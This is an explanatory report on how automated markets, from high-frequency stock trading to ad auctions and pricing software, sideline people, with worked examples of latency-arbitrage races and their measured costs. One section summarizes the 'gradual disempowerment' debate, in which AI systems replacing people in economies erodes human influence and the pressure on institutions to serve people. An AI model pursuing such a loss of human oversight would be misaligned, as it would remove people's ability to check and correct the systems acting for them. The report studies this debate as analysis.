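# How Fast Automated Markets Sideline People, and Which Rules Have Kept Them In

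## How markets came to run at machine speed

In an automated market, computer programs make the offers, match them or set the prices, while people choose the goals and limits beforehand. Stock exchanges automated early. Online advertising followed, and so did the pricing of shop goods, motor fuel and rented homes, though less completely. People in these markets used to deal mostly with other people, at the pace of speech and paper. Software now does much of that dealing, and on exchanges it often finishes before anyone could notice that a price had moved. Economists and regulators have since tried to establish who lost access, who got worse prices, who gained, and whether any rule has kept a place for people who cannot react in a fraction of a second.

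### The order book

Most exchanges run on a limit order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell. A limit order names a price and a quantity, and it waits on the list until someone accepts it or its owner withdraws it. A market order names only a quantity and trades at once against the best offers waiting. Suppose the book for one share has five lines:

| Trader | Offer | Price | Shares | Arrived |
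|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sell | $10.03 | 400 | 10:00:07 |
| B | Sell | $10.02 | 200 | 10:00:05 |
| C | Buy | $10.00 | 300 | 10:00:01 |
| D | Buy | $10.00 | 100 | 10:00:04 |
| E | Buy | $9.99 | 500 | 10:00:02 |

Anyone who wants to trade immediately pays $10.02 a share to buy or gets $10.00 to sell. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, a basic cost of trading. Someone who buys 100 shares and sells them a moment later gets back $2 less than she paid. Large orders cost more per share. A buyer of 300 shares takes all 200 of B's and pays A $10.03 for the rest.

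Now a seller sends a market order for 350 shares. C and D both bid $10.00, but C came first, so C buys 300 shares and D gets the remaining 50. E arrived before D but gets nothing because E bid less. Exchanges call this rule price-time priority, which means that the best-priced orders are filled first and orders at the same price are filled in order of arrival.

The rule rewards traders for committing early. A waiting order shows everyone what price its owner would accept, and it may be filled at a bad price if news breaks, so few traders would post one if latecomers could share the trade on equal terms. A latecomer who wants to go ahead of C has to bid $10.01, which narrows the spread.

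Market makers are traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, which keeps the list stocked when no ordinary buyer or seller is around. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 earns $2. But offers can go stale. If news lifts the value of the share to $10.10 while the market maker is still offering to sell at $10.02, the first person to buy 100 shares gains $8 at the market maker's expense, which wipes out the earnings from four round trips. Economists call such losses adverse selection, and market makers widen their spreads to cover them. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the idea to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, in which a dealer sets prices knowing that some customers are better informed. A customer with no private information can also cause the market maker losses by reacting sooner to public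 news, a practice called latency arbitrage.

### From trading floors to matching engines

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors, in pits and at desks still handled the large majority of financial trades, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Almost all trading in the main types of asset is now electronic. Exchanges replaced the floor with the matching engine, a program that keeps the order book and pairs buyers with sellers. By the late 2000s, Aldridge writes, high-frequency firms, whose automated trading depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second, had taken over market making on most venues. The timing varied by country. In India, Mampatta (2026) reports, most share trading a decade ago still involved calling a dealer at a brokerage.

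The participants changed much more than the rules did. Electronic exchanges kept the order book and price-time priority, versions of which trading floors had already used. Aquilina and colleagues point out that computers apply time priority far more literally than people do. Two brokers who shouted in the same second were, for practical purposes, tied, but a matching engine handles messages one at a time, so one order always comes first, even if the gap is a few millionths of a second.

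Once the smallest gap in time could decide a trade, it became worth paying to reduce latency, the delay between an event and the moment a participant's response reaches the market. Latency includes the time the news takes to reach the trader, the time the trader takes to decide, and the time the order takes to reach the market. A program can cut the decision time to almost nothing, leaving the travel time, which depends on distance. A signal takes roughly five microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel a kilometre through glass fibre, so firms pay for co-location, the right to keep their own servers in the exchange's data centre. They also buy direct data feeds, which deliver an exchange's order-by-order record faster than the consolidated public feed that combines prices from all US exchanges.

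Distance matters between exchanges too, because the same share trades in many places. Aquilina and colleagues counted 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues for US stocks. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, reports in its *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026) that the three biggest exchange companies together handled only 45.1 percent of the shares traded in the United States that month. A price change on one venue makes offers on the others out of date, and firms have built microwave links and laid undersea cables to get that information first. Some have moved their trading programs from software into the circuitry of specialised chips. Around 2011 people in the business commonly measured trading speed in milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Ten years later they were using microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths).

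Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic markets clearly made trading cheaper. But they note that most of the decline in costs seems to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before the race for speed had reached microseconds. The benefit of replacing the trading floor with computers is therefore poor evidence for the benefit of the last few microseconds, though arguments about high-frequency trading often conflate the two.

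### Advertising slots and price tags

Online advertising went through a similar change. Publishers' sales staff used to negotiate with advertisers or their agencies over blocks of space, as newspapers did. Much of that space is now auctioned automatically, one slot at a time, while the web page or app loads, a process the industry calls real-time bidding. Programs acting for advertisers receive a description of the slot and its likely viewer, then bid or decline, and the winner's advertisement appears with the rest of the page. People on both sides set budgets and goals beforehand and read reports afterwards, but none of them looks at the individual sale.

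Prices for shop goods, fuel and rented homes have no central exchange and usually no auction. The seller still posts a price and the customer accepts or refuses it, but the seller may now use a pricing algorithm, which is software that sets or recommends the price, often in response to what rivals charge. Online shops were a natural place to begin because a new price on a web page costs nothing to print and a program can collect competitors' prices from their pages. Filling stations can change an electronic sign from a distance, and some landlords use software that recommends a rent for each vacant flat. Machine speed has a looser meaning in these markets. A shop that revises its prices several times a day is slow compared with an exchange, but fast compared with a shopper who buys once a week or a rival whose manager updates prices on Mondays.

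### How much of the trading is automated

The best current figures for a stock exchange come from India, where the National Stock Exchange publishes turnover by the route each order takes. Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Pulse*, give these shares for its cash market, where investors buy and sell the shares themselves:

| Share of cash-market turnover | Year to March 2015 | April–June 2026 |
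|---|---|---|
| Co-located servers | 21.9% | 43.0% |
| Brokers' dealer terminals | 62.8% | 21.1% |
| Mobile phones | 1.1% | 22.7% |
| All algorithmic trading, by any route | 39% | 57% |

In equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on shares or share indices, the proportion of algorithmic trading rose from 50 to 66 percent over the same period. The change is uneven even within one exchange. Dealer terminals still carried 56.4 percent of turnover in commodity derivatives in the spring of 2026. Individuals also remain active in the cash market, where they accounted for 33.1 percent of turnover in those months, almost as much as the firms that trade with their own money. They have mostly switched from using a dealer to trading on their phones.

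Algorithmic trading is a broader category than high-frequency trading, and includes programs that, for instance, spend an afternoon selling a pension fund's shares in small pieces. Figures for high-frequency trading alone are older and less reliable, partly because people disagree about what to count. Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) found no universal or legal definition, and put the share at roughly 55 percent of US trading volume at the time. For Europe the usual range is 24 to 43 percent. The trade press still presents this range as current, for example in WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, but it is based on 100 stocks in a single month, May 2013, according to the summary in CMS's *ESMA* (2014). The range is wide because different methods were applied to the same trades. Both the US and European figures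 are good evidence that high-frequency trading was already a large part of the market by the mid-2010s, but weak evidence of its size today.

Display advertising, the banners and videos on web pages and in apps, is more automated. EMARKETER's *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending* (2025) estimated that advertisers placed 51.7 percent of worldwide display spending through automated channels in 2014, and forecast 90.0 percent for 2026. EMARKETER expected automated buying to account for 96.8 percent of the growth in display spending in 2025. These figures overstate the role of auctions because the firm's definition (EMARKETER, 2026) covers any display ad that software sells or delivers, including blocks of space sold without an auction.

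Automated pricing is much harder to measure in retail, because a price tag doesn't show whether a manager or a program set the price.

### Time scales

"Fast" can mean very different lengths of time in these markets. The table compares the main intervals with the time a person takes to press a button when a light comes on, which is about the quickest deliberate response people can make.

| Event | Approximate time | How many fit into one human reaction | Basis |
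|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a short message and deciding what to do | Several seconds | Less than one | Ordinary reading speed, about four words a second |
| Reacting to a visual signal | 0.2 seconds | 1 | Common round figure for simple reaction tests |
| Auction of an advertising slot | 0.1 seconds | 2 | Customary industry time limit |
| Delay that the US exchange IEX applies to incoming orders | 350 microseconds | About 570 | Aldridge |
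| Winner's lead over the first loser in a typical trading race | 5–10 microseconds | 20,000–40,000 | Aquilina and colleagues, London data from 2015 |

The first three rows are rules of thumb that vary by individual and auction, but doubling or halving any of them would not change the order of the table. The last row is a measurement from nine weeks of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange. At that scale, small random variations in the exchange's computer system can change who wins. In about 4 percent of races, they put the winner's message ahead of the first loser's even though it had arrived slightly later.

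The two human rows measure different things. A person takes a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, but a trader who sees a price fall needs seconds at best to work out why it fell and whether to act. An advertising auction lasts long enough for a person to perceive, but is far too short for anyone to consider a bid. The IEX delay, an example of a speed bump, is shorter than a blink.

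### What "machine-facing" means

A market is machine-facing when its interface, data and rules are designed for software participants. People may still own the money and make the large decisions, but they have to trade through a program, either their own or somebody else's.

Traders and exchanges communicate through a stream of messages in a fixed format. When an investor taps "buy" on a phone, her broker's software checks the order, chooses where to send it and writes the message. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) defines the order book as a data structure, and its contents are informative mainly to a reader who can keep up with them. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains that the next price move is more likely to be upward when more shares are waiting on the buying side than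 on the selling side. A program can recalculate that balance after every new order and cancellation, while a person looking at a screen sees a snapshot that may already be out of date. Order-book data also omit orders that arrived too late to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues could study the losers of races only because British financial law allowed a formal request for the exchange's message records.

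As trading has become automated, regulators have begun to spend a good deal of effort on how firms build and supervise their trading programs. A recent supervisory briefing from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, covers testing, the checks a program must pass before its orders go out, and firms that buy their algorithms from outside suppliers. Such rules may well protect people, but they do so indirectly, by governing the software between people and the market.

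Advertising auctions are machine-facing in the same sense, because the time limit is too short for anyone to bid by hand. In retail, the machine-facing part is between sellers, where one seller's program reads another's prices. Shoppers still read an ordinary price tag and can take as long as they like.

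## Five ways a market can sideline people

A shopper in no hurry can still pay too much, if the shops' programs have settled on a high price. A floor broker who lost his job to a matching engine may now trade his own savings more cheaply than he ever could. People say that machines have sidelined both of them, but they have different complaints, and a rule that helped the shopper might do nothing for the broker. The word covers at least five things:

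| Form | What happens to a person | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | She cannot enter a market, or cannot take up a particular role in it | Who fills the role, and what it costs to start |
| Disadvantage | She can enter, but on worse terms | Prices and fees, compared across participants |
| Displacement | A program takes over work she used to do | Jobs and earnings |
| Dependence | She can take part only through a machine she cannot check | Whether another route exists, and what the machine's owner discloses |
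| Loss of oversight | She lacks the time or the understanding to step in | How long a fault takes to do its damage, and who could have stopped it |

Whether a small investor is at a disadvantage depends on the comparison. If she once lost six cents a share to the spread and now loses two, while a fast firm loses one, she is better off than she was but worse off than the firm. Whether that gap is a problem depends partly on why the firm pays less. If the firm gets a discount for trading in bulk, her slowness didn't cause the gap.

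Dependence and loss of oversight overlap, since someone who does not understand a program can neither check nor correct it, but either can occur alone. An investor who can trade only through a phone app may have all week to decide whether to sell, but no way to check whether the app found her the best price. A pension fund that wrote its own trading program, and could still trade by telephone, does not depend on anyone else's machine. But if the program goes wrong and sells half the fund's shares within a second, the fund has still lost oversight.

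### Hard cases

Suppose a small investor, who trades more cheaply than ever, tries acting as a market maker from her phone. No exchange rule stops her. She offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell at $10.02, and she completes 20 round trips of 100 shares at a profit of $2 each. On ten other occasions, good news lifts the share's value to $10.10, and someone faster buys 100 shares from her at $10.02 before she can withdraw her offer, so she loses $8 each time. In total, she earns $40 and loses $80. A firm with the same trades that withdraws in time on nine of the ten occasions loses only $8 and keeps $32.

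Her slowness shuts her out of market making but doesn't hurt her as a buyer. If competition among fast firms then narrows the spread to one cent, she pays less when she buys, while her prospects as a market maker get even worse, because the same 20 round trips bring in only $20.

People can also become dependent on automation they chose freely. The owner of an online shoe shop hands her advertising to auto-bidding software, choosing a budget and a sales target and letting the software set the bids. If she can switch it off for a fortnight, compare sales and go back to bidding herself, she has delegated a chore. She becomes dependent if bidding by hand no longer wins anything and her only information about the software's performance comes from the company that sells it. Her consent at the start does not show that she can still go back, because two years later nobody in the shop may remember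 how to bid. And if an employee used to do the bidding, the owner's free choice displaced him.

Sometimes a machine loses to other machines. Suppose a trading firm keeps its server 50 kilometres from the exchange. Its signals take about 250 microseconds to travel through the glass fibre, so it keeps losing races to rivals in the exchange's own data centre. The firm may have a fair grievance, but human slowness did not cause it. People may still bear the loss, for example if the server trades for a pension fund. Cheaper space in the data centre might then help pensioners, but the market would remain just as closed to anyone who wants to make quotes by hand.

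### Sincere and sophisticated families

Market rules can reward skills other than speed. Economists have studied an earlier case, the assignment of school places, in which nobody needed to act fast.

Until 2005, Boston's public schools filled their places in rounds. In the first round, each school considered only children who had listed it first, and admitted them in order of priority, which depended on factors such as living nearby or having a sibling there. It considered children who had listed it second only if it had seats left. A family that listed a popular school first and didn't get in could therefore find its second choice already full. Experienced parents knew this, and some met regularly to share tactics, such as listing a less popular school first.

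Imagine three schools, Ash, Birch and Cedar, with one seat each. Dora, Carla and Ben all like Ash best, then Birch, then Cedar. Dora has the best claim to Ash, and Carla has a better claim than Ben to both Ash and Birch. Carla's parents list the schools in their true order. Ben's parents see that he has no chance at Ash, so they list Birch first. Dora gets Ash and Ben gets Birch in the first round, and Carla ends up at Cedar, although she had a better claim than Ben to the seat he took.

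Boston replaced this rule with deferred acceptance, under which schools assign places provisionally until the process ends. After Ash turned her away, Carla would apply to Birch and take the seat from Ben. Under the new rule, no family can gain by misstating its preferences.

Economists would call Carla's parents sincere and Ben's sophisticated. Economists proved in 2008 that sophisticated families do at least as well under the old rule as under the new one, provided that none of them could gain by changing its list and that, if several outcomes meet this condition, they reach the one that suits them best. That may explain why the leader of one parents' group opposed the change at a public hearing and asked instead for more help in making informed choices. Teaching families the tactics is a different remedy from changing the rule. The same analysis showed that a sincere family that learns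 the tactics gains or at least does not lose, while the families that already knew them gain nothing and may lose.

Sincere families do not always lose, however. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) models large school systems that sort children into broad priority groups. In the model, many sincere students would prefer the old rule, and many sophisticated students would prefer the new one. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know that they are. Showing that a rule rewards skill is therefore not enough to establish who ends up worse off, and the same is true of rules that reward speed.

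### Four tests of participation

In this report, participation is meaningful if a person can enter the market, does not get worse terms because she is slow, can understand the result, and can intervene or leave. Reasonable people would disagree about each of these tests.

People must be able to enter a market in practice, not just be formally allowed to. A small investor meets this test as a buyer but not as a market maker. Someone who judges markets only by what they cost customers would drop the test, arguing that people don't need to be able to make markets any more than they need to generate their own electricity.

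The test of terms compares two orders that differ only in how fast their owners can react. If the slower owner regularly gets the worse price, the market fails the test. Professional market makers might object that they can offer a narrow spread only because they react quickly. Some egalitarians would find the test too lenient, because it excuses bad terms that come from inexperience or poor advice. Carla, for example, lost her seat because her parents were honest on the form, and having a year to fill it in would not have helped her.

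To understand a trade, an investor should be able to find out what price she got, what other prices were on offer at that moment and why her broker sent the order where it did. She does not need to read code. Power to intervene means being able to stop or correct a program before it has done most of its damage. Leaving is an alternative only if a person can do without the market, so it is open to someone shopping for shoes but not to a tenant who needs somewhere to live.

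The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains an objection to both the understanding and the intervention tests. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. "Aligned" means roughly that the AI serves the interests of the people it acts for. A person who panics and overrides a sound trading program is a small example. But the objection depends on the AI being aligned, and somebody has to be able to check that. An auditor whom the investor has good reason to trust might do so in her place, which would weaken the understanding test without abolishing it.

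### The argument, step by step

The general case that fast markets sideline people runs like this:

1. Market rules reward whoever reacts first.
2. Machines react faster than people.
3. Competition makes speed necessary, because participants who stay slow lose business to those who do not.
4. People who cannot match the speed lose their roles or get worse terms.

The main objection to the opening premise is that rules can be changed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises AI forecasts that assume technology determines what society does with it. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through. Price-time priority, for example, is a rule that exchanges wrote and that they or their regulators could replace.

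It is less clear whether they would. Jedlička himself stresses lock-in, where sunk costs and routines make early choices hard to reverse. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) gives a more specific reason for doubt. Competition keeps US exchanges' trading fees close to zero, and in 2015 they averaged $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade. But only Nasdaq can sell space beside its own servers. Budish, Lee and Shim estimated that exchanges earned $675–790 million from selling fast data and access in 2015 and, assuming 10 percent annual growth, $1.3–1.5 billion in 2022.

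In a model by Budish and his co-authors, an exchange that alone adopted a design that didn't reward speed would attract traders and could charge them for the improvement. Once rivals copied it, competition would push trading fees back down, and the exchanges would have lost their income from speed. They would all be worse off than they are now, so each has a reason not to switch. A regulator could order the change. Budish and his co-authors think a smaller push might also work, such as a modest period of protection from imitators for the first exchange to switch. This is a theoretical result, though it fits the fees they document and the reluctance of the big exchanges to switch. The objection still holds as a claim about what regulators could do, but the result weakens it as a prediction of what exchanges will do on their own.

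Machines react faster than people, but people can use machines too. An investor who taps "buy" on her phone already does, and she shares the cost of her broker's software with its other customers. Using a machine helps a great deal with sending an order to the right exchange. But in a race that only one participant can win, it helps only whoever has the fastest machine, and if everyone upgrades equally, they have spent money to stay in the same order. A customer who was once excluded may also become dependent on the machine if she has no way to check what it does for her.

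The claim about competition is harder to judge. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems outcompete human traders. The firm's success encourages its competitors to adopt AI as well. Yet this competition may also benefit people who stay slow. If market makers use their speed to avoid losses and then undercut one another, the spread narrows for everybody. Investors benefit when firms compete to offer them better prices, but firms that compete to reach stale quotes first may spend the proceeds on cables and chips, and the spread may widen. Both kinds of competition can occur in the same market at the same time, so theory alone cannot determine the net effect.

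The last step is open to the objection that people can lose a role without becoming worse off. Most investors never wanted to be market makers, and many shop owners would be glad to stop thinking about advertising bids. A displaced broker can lose his living while thousands of his former customers pay less, so any judgment about welfare has to count both. The objection is weaker where a role gave people something besides income, such as bargaining power or the skill to notice when a program has gone wrong.

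### If the economy stops needing people

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, takes that last worry much further. In 80,000 Hours' summary, the argument starts with the observation that large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests, partly because people vote, buy things and supply the work and thought these systems need. As AI systems replace people in those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because each firm or government that hands over a decision gains by it at first. A failure in one system can also spread to others, for instance when powerful companies influence the state.

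If the paper is right, losing a role may harm people little at first but a great deal later. But the paper is a forecast about whole societies, not a finding about existing exchanges. 80,000 Hours takes it seriously but says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written over a couple of days, finds the economic argument for gradual disempowerment unconvincing. It argues that people who no longer earn wages can still own capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The more likely danger, on this view, is that some people become much more powerful than others. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

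Defenders of the paper replied in a comment thread, *Also very rough response*. They pointed out that property and taxation both depend on the state, and that a person with no wages has more to lose if the state fails her. A worker who loses her savings can earn again, while a pensioner may starve. Income can also be collected in someone's name without giving that person much say, as Britain's tax office collects revenue in the name of the King. One defender noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Another participant replied that such restrictions limit AI systems at least as much as people, so they would widen the gap between investors without moving wealth from people to machines.

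Neither side disputes that many people could lose economic influence, but they disagree about whether a small group of owners would keep it. For an ordinary investor, the main question is whether owning shares through a program she does not control is enough to protect her once nobody needs her work.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and his co-authors include the feedback that would speed up the loss of influence but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, collective bargaining and conflict. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries with different institutions, and points to the European Union's stricter AI laws. But his own historical examples give some reason to be cautious about relying on resistance. They include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines two decades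 later, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

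## How slower traders lose money to faster ones

Disadvantage is the easiest of the five forms of sidelining to measure in money. Economists have come closest to measuring it for latency arbitrage, which is trading against quotes that public news has made out of date. The firm with the outdated quote will usually lose, even if every firm in the market learns the news at the same moment and has equally fast computers.

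### A race between equals

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013), Budish, Cramton and Shim built a model that explains why slower traders lose money to faster ones. A later version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015. Their main example is a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the futures price jumps in Chicago, the fund's shares are worth more too, but the quotes in New York are briefly out of date.

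Suppose ten firms are watching Chicago. One of them is the market maker in New York, where a share of the fund is worth $100.00. It offers to buy at $99.99 and to sell at $100.01. The race then goes like this:

1. The Chicago price jumps, and a share of the fund is now worth $100.10.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at $100.01.
3. At the same moment, each of the other nine firms sends an order to buy at $100.01.
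4. The exchange handles the ten messages one at a time. Because the firms are equally fast, chance decides which comes first.
5. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If one of the nine orders comes first, that firm pays $100.01 for a share worth $100.10, and the market maker loses nine cents.

If N equally fast firms are in the race, including the market maker, the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N. With ten firms, it has a one-in-ten chance of escaping. When a rival wins the race, traders call it sniping. A market maker slower than its rivals would lose every time.

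Snipers trade on public information, unlike the better-informed customers in Glosten and Milgrom's model. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) treats profits from private information as a normal part of markets, but argues that information everyone shares is supposed to get into prices for free. He attributes the snipers' profits to exchanges accepting orders at any instant and processing them one at a time.

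### What investors pay for the race

The market maker has to recover its losses from someone. In the model, investors arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one share at once, and each pays half the spread, the distance between the quote and what the share is worth. Competition between the firms settles the spread where two amounts are equal:

investor arrivals × half the spread = jump arrivals × expected gain beyond half the spread

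In symbols, λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2). Here λ_invest is the number of investors per minute, λ_jump is the number of price jumps per minute, s is the spread and J is the size of a jump. Pr is the chance that a jump is big enough to be worth racing for, and E is the average profit when it is.

Suppose nine investors arrive each minute, and the share's value jumps up or down by ten cents once a minute. If half the spread is h cents, then 9 × h = 1 × (10 − h), so h is 1 cent. Investors pay nine cents a minute in total, and the winner of each race gains nine cents.

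The condition does not include the number of firms, even though a market maker with more rivals loses more of its races. The table shows why, using the same nine investors and one jump. Amounts are averages per minute.

| Firms in the race | Market maker's income from investors | Its loss to snipers | What it keeps | Gain of each sniper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9¢ | 6¢ | 3¢ | 3¢ |
| 10 | 9¢ | 8.1¢ | 0.9¢ | 0.9¢ |
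| 90 | 9¢ | 8.9¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ |

A market maker can always stop quoting and become a sniper, so it has to earn at least as much as a sniper does. With N firms competing, the market maker loses the prize with probability (N − 1)/N and gives up a 1/N chance of winning it as a sniper. These fractions add up to one whatever N is, so extra rivals increase the market maker's losses by exactly as much as they reduce what it could earn by switching.

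The number of firms depends on what speed costs. If keeping up with the fastest costs 0.9 cents a minute, ten firms enter, and if it costs 3 cents, only three do. Either way, the firms together spend nine cents a minute on speed, which is everything the investors paid. Cheaper technology therefore brings in more firms without changing the spread. Faster technology doesn't narrow the spread either, because firms race one another with the new machines just as they did with the old ones.

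Slowing every firm down equally would therefore not help investors. The firms would gain, because they could compete for the same profits without buying high-speed cables. But each firm could earn even more by secretly buying one, so they cannot sustain an agreement to slow down.

In the model, investors pay more when there are fewer of them. With four a minute instead of nine, half the spread rises from 1 cent to 2, because fewer people cover the same losses. Large orders also cost more per share. A market maker that offers two shares can lose on both when the price jumps, but it earns money on the second only from investors who want two. If three of the nine do, then 3 × h = 10 − h, and the second share costs 2.5 cents more than it is worth. In practice, a large investor would split the order, which this part of the model leaves out.

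### Chicago and New York, millisecond by millisecond

Budish and colleagues tested these ideas on exchange records from 2005 to 2011. They first measured how closely the futures contract and the fund moved together over different lengths of time. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two prices always moved in step, and 0 that their movements were unrelated. These are the median figures for 2011:

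| Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.997 |
| 1 minute | 0.980 |
| 1 second | 0.688 |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.462 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.092 |
| 1 millisecond | 0.007 |

The prices of the two investments move almost identically at speeds a person can follow on a screen, but over a millisecond their movements are practically unrelated. The same was true of pairs of similar companies, such as the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's.

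Budish and colleagues acknowledge that this result proves little on its own. The prices could not move at the same instant, because light takes about four milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York and each investment has its own order book. The gap matters only if someone could profit from it. By applying a simple trading rule to the records, they found an average of about 890 opportunities a day to do so, worth roughly $75 million a year. These profits are hypothetical, and the annual figure assumes that other exchanges offered opportunities like those on the one they had data for.

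The trend over time is better evidence for the model. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet the typical profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. Competition usually reduces an easy profit, but here it only shortened the time available to take it. Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between the two cities, which cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within three years, microwave links had cut it to 8.5.

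### Counting the races in London

Aquilina and colleagues set out to measure how much latency arbitrage costs a whole market, which one pair of investments cannot show. They used 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange's records, including failed attempts. The messages covered the 350 largest companies listed in Britain over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel quotes for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, within a window that averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, it would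 have had fewer than four such clusters a day.

The winner of a race typically finished 5 to 10 microseconds ahead. Races took up about 0.0001 percent of the trading day but accounted for around 20 percent of the volume. The average prize was about £2. Six firms had over 80 percent of the wins and over 80 percent of the losses, so the same few firms repeatedly raced each other.

Market makers did even worse than the model predicts. In a race among three equally fast participants, the median number, a market maker should cancel first one time in three. In London, a cancellation came first in only about 10 percent of races, largely because most owners of stale quotes never tried to cancel. The top six firms tried in about 35 percent of the races in which their own quotes were at stake, and everyone else in fewer than 8 percent. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the other firms usually learned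 their quote was stale from the message that somebody had traded against it.

Money flowed from slower participants to faster ones. Participants outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the quotes that racers hit, by value, but did only about 20 percent of the hitting. Four of the top six specialised in sniping and took five times as much as they supplied. But speed gave little protection to firms that kept quoting. When racers hit their quotes, the top six lost nearly as much per pound traded as slower firms did.

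Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trades, or 42p on a £10,000 trade. If the cost falls only on trades outside races, which is closer to an ordinary investor's position, it rises to 0.53 basis points, or 53p. Half the spread on a £10,000 trade was about £3.20, so racing accounted for roughly a sixth of it. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that a market design without latency arbitrage, such as batch auctions, would make trading about 17 percent cheaper by this measure.

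### Do people pay for it?

Nearly all the traders racing to be first are machines, and much of the money passes between trading firms. People can still end up paying in at least two ways.

Slower traders lose money to faster ones mainly through the spread. Anyone who buys or sells at the quoted price pays it, including pension funds. The part that covers sniping is tiny for each saver. If someone has £50,000 in a fund that replaces half its shares every year, the fund sells £25,000 of her shares and buys another £25,000. At 0.53 basis points, the races cost her £2.65 a year, compared with £250 for an annual fund charge of half a percent. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about latency arbitrage when they plan their savings.

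An investor's quote can also be stale. Someone who leaves an order to sell at a fixed price has made the same kind of offer as a market maker, but can't cancel it in a few microseconds. The slower participants who supplied most of the quotes in London's races presumably included brokers' programs working for investors, although the study does not separate them from slower trading firms. In about 12 percent of races, the way the best price had changed in the previous tenth of a millisecond suggests a different trigger. An investor's program may have posted an attractive offer that the fast firms then raced to accept.

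The market fails the test of terms when an investor loses money because she is slow to withdraw a stale order. She can avoid this risk by trading at the quoted price instead, but then she pays the spread.

Each person loses little, but the total is large for the firms that collect it. Scaled up, the London figures imply losses of about £60 million a year across all trading in British shares, and nearly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The harm looks more like a very small levy on almost everybody than a wrong done to any particular saver, and much of the money goes on cables, chips and engineers' salaries. A fund that trades £1 billion of shares would notice the levy, since at 0.53 basis points the races cost it about £53,000.

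### How far to trust the estimates

Some people in the industry deny that there is much to measure. Bill Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said in 2016 that widespread latency arbitrage was a myth. The London records make that hard to maintain for London, at least as a claim about how often races happen. The cost is less certain, because it depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

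| Longest gap allowed between messages | Share of volume in races | Cost on £10,000 traded outside races | Saving if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 22p | 7% |
| Main method, about 200 microseconds | 21% | 53p | 17% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | £1.31 | 42% |

A short window excludes competitors slightly behind the leaders, but a long one may include firms that were reacting to different news. Aquilina and colleagues chose 3 milliseconds as the upper limit after consulting people in the industry, but they admit the choice is partly subjective. Even at that limit, the imaginary saver would lose less than £7 a year.

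In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later, so the racers were often acting on a good guess, not on certain knowledge as in the model. The global figure is much less reliable than the London one because it applies results from one exchange in 2015 to countries where shares trade on more or fewer venues and under different rules.

A more basic problem is that the 17 percent fall in the spread was calculated, not observed. Aquilina and colleagues measured what racers gained, then used the model to estimate what investors would save. The estimate assumes that market makers would pass on all their savings and that a replacement for the present design would add no new costs.

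Defenders of high-frequency trading also object that counting only the losses from speed leaves out its benefits. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) lists several findings of such benefits. For example, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders tend to push prices toward their lasting level and to trade against temporary errors. Fast firms may also be more willing to hold shares from the time one investor sells until another wants to buy.

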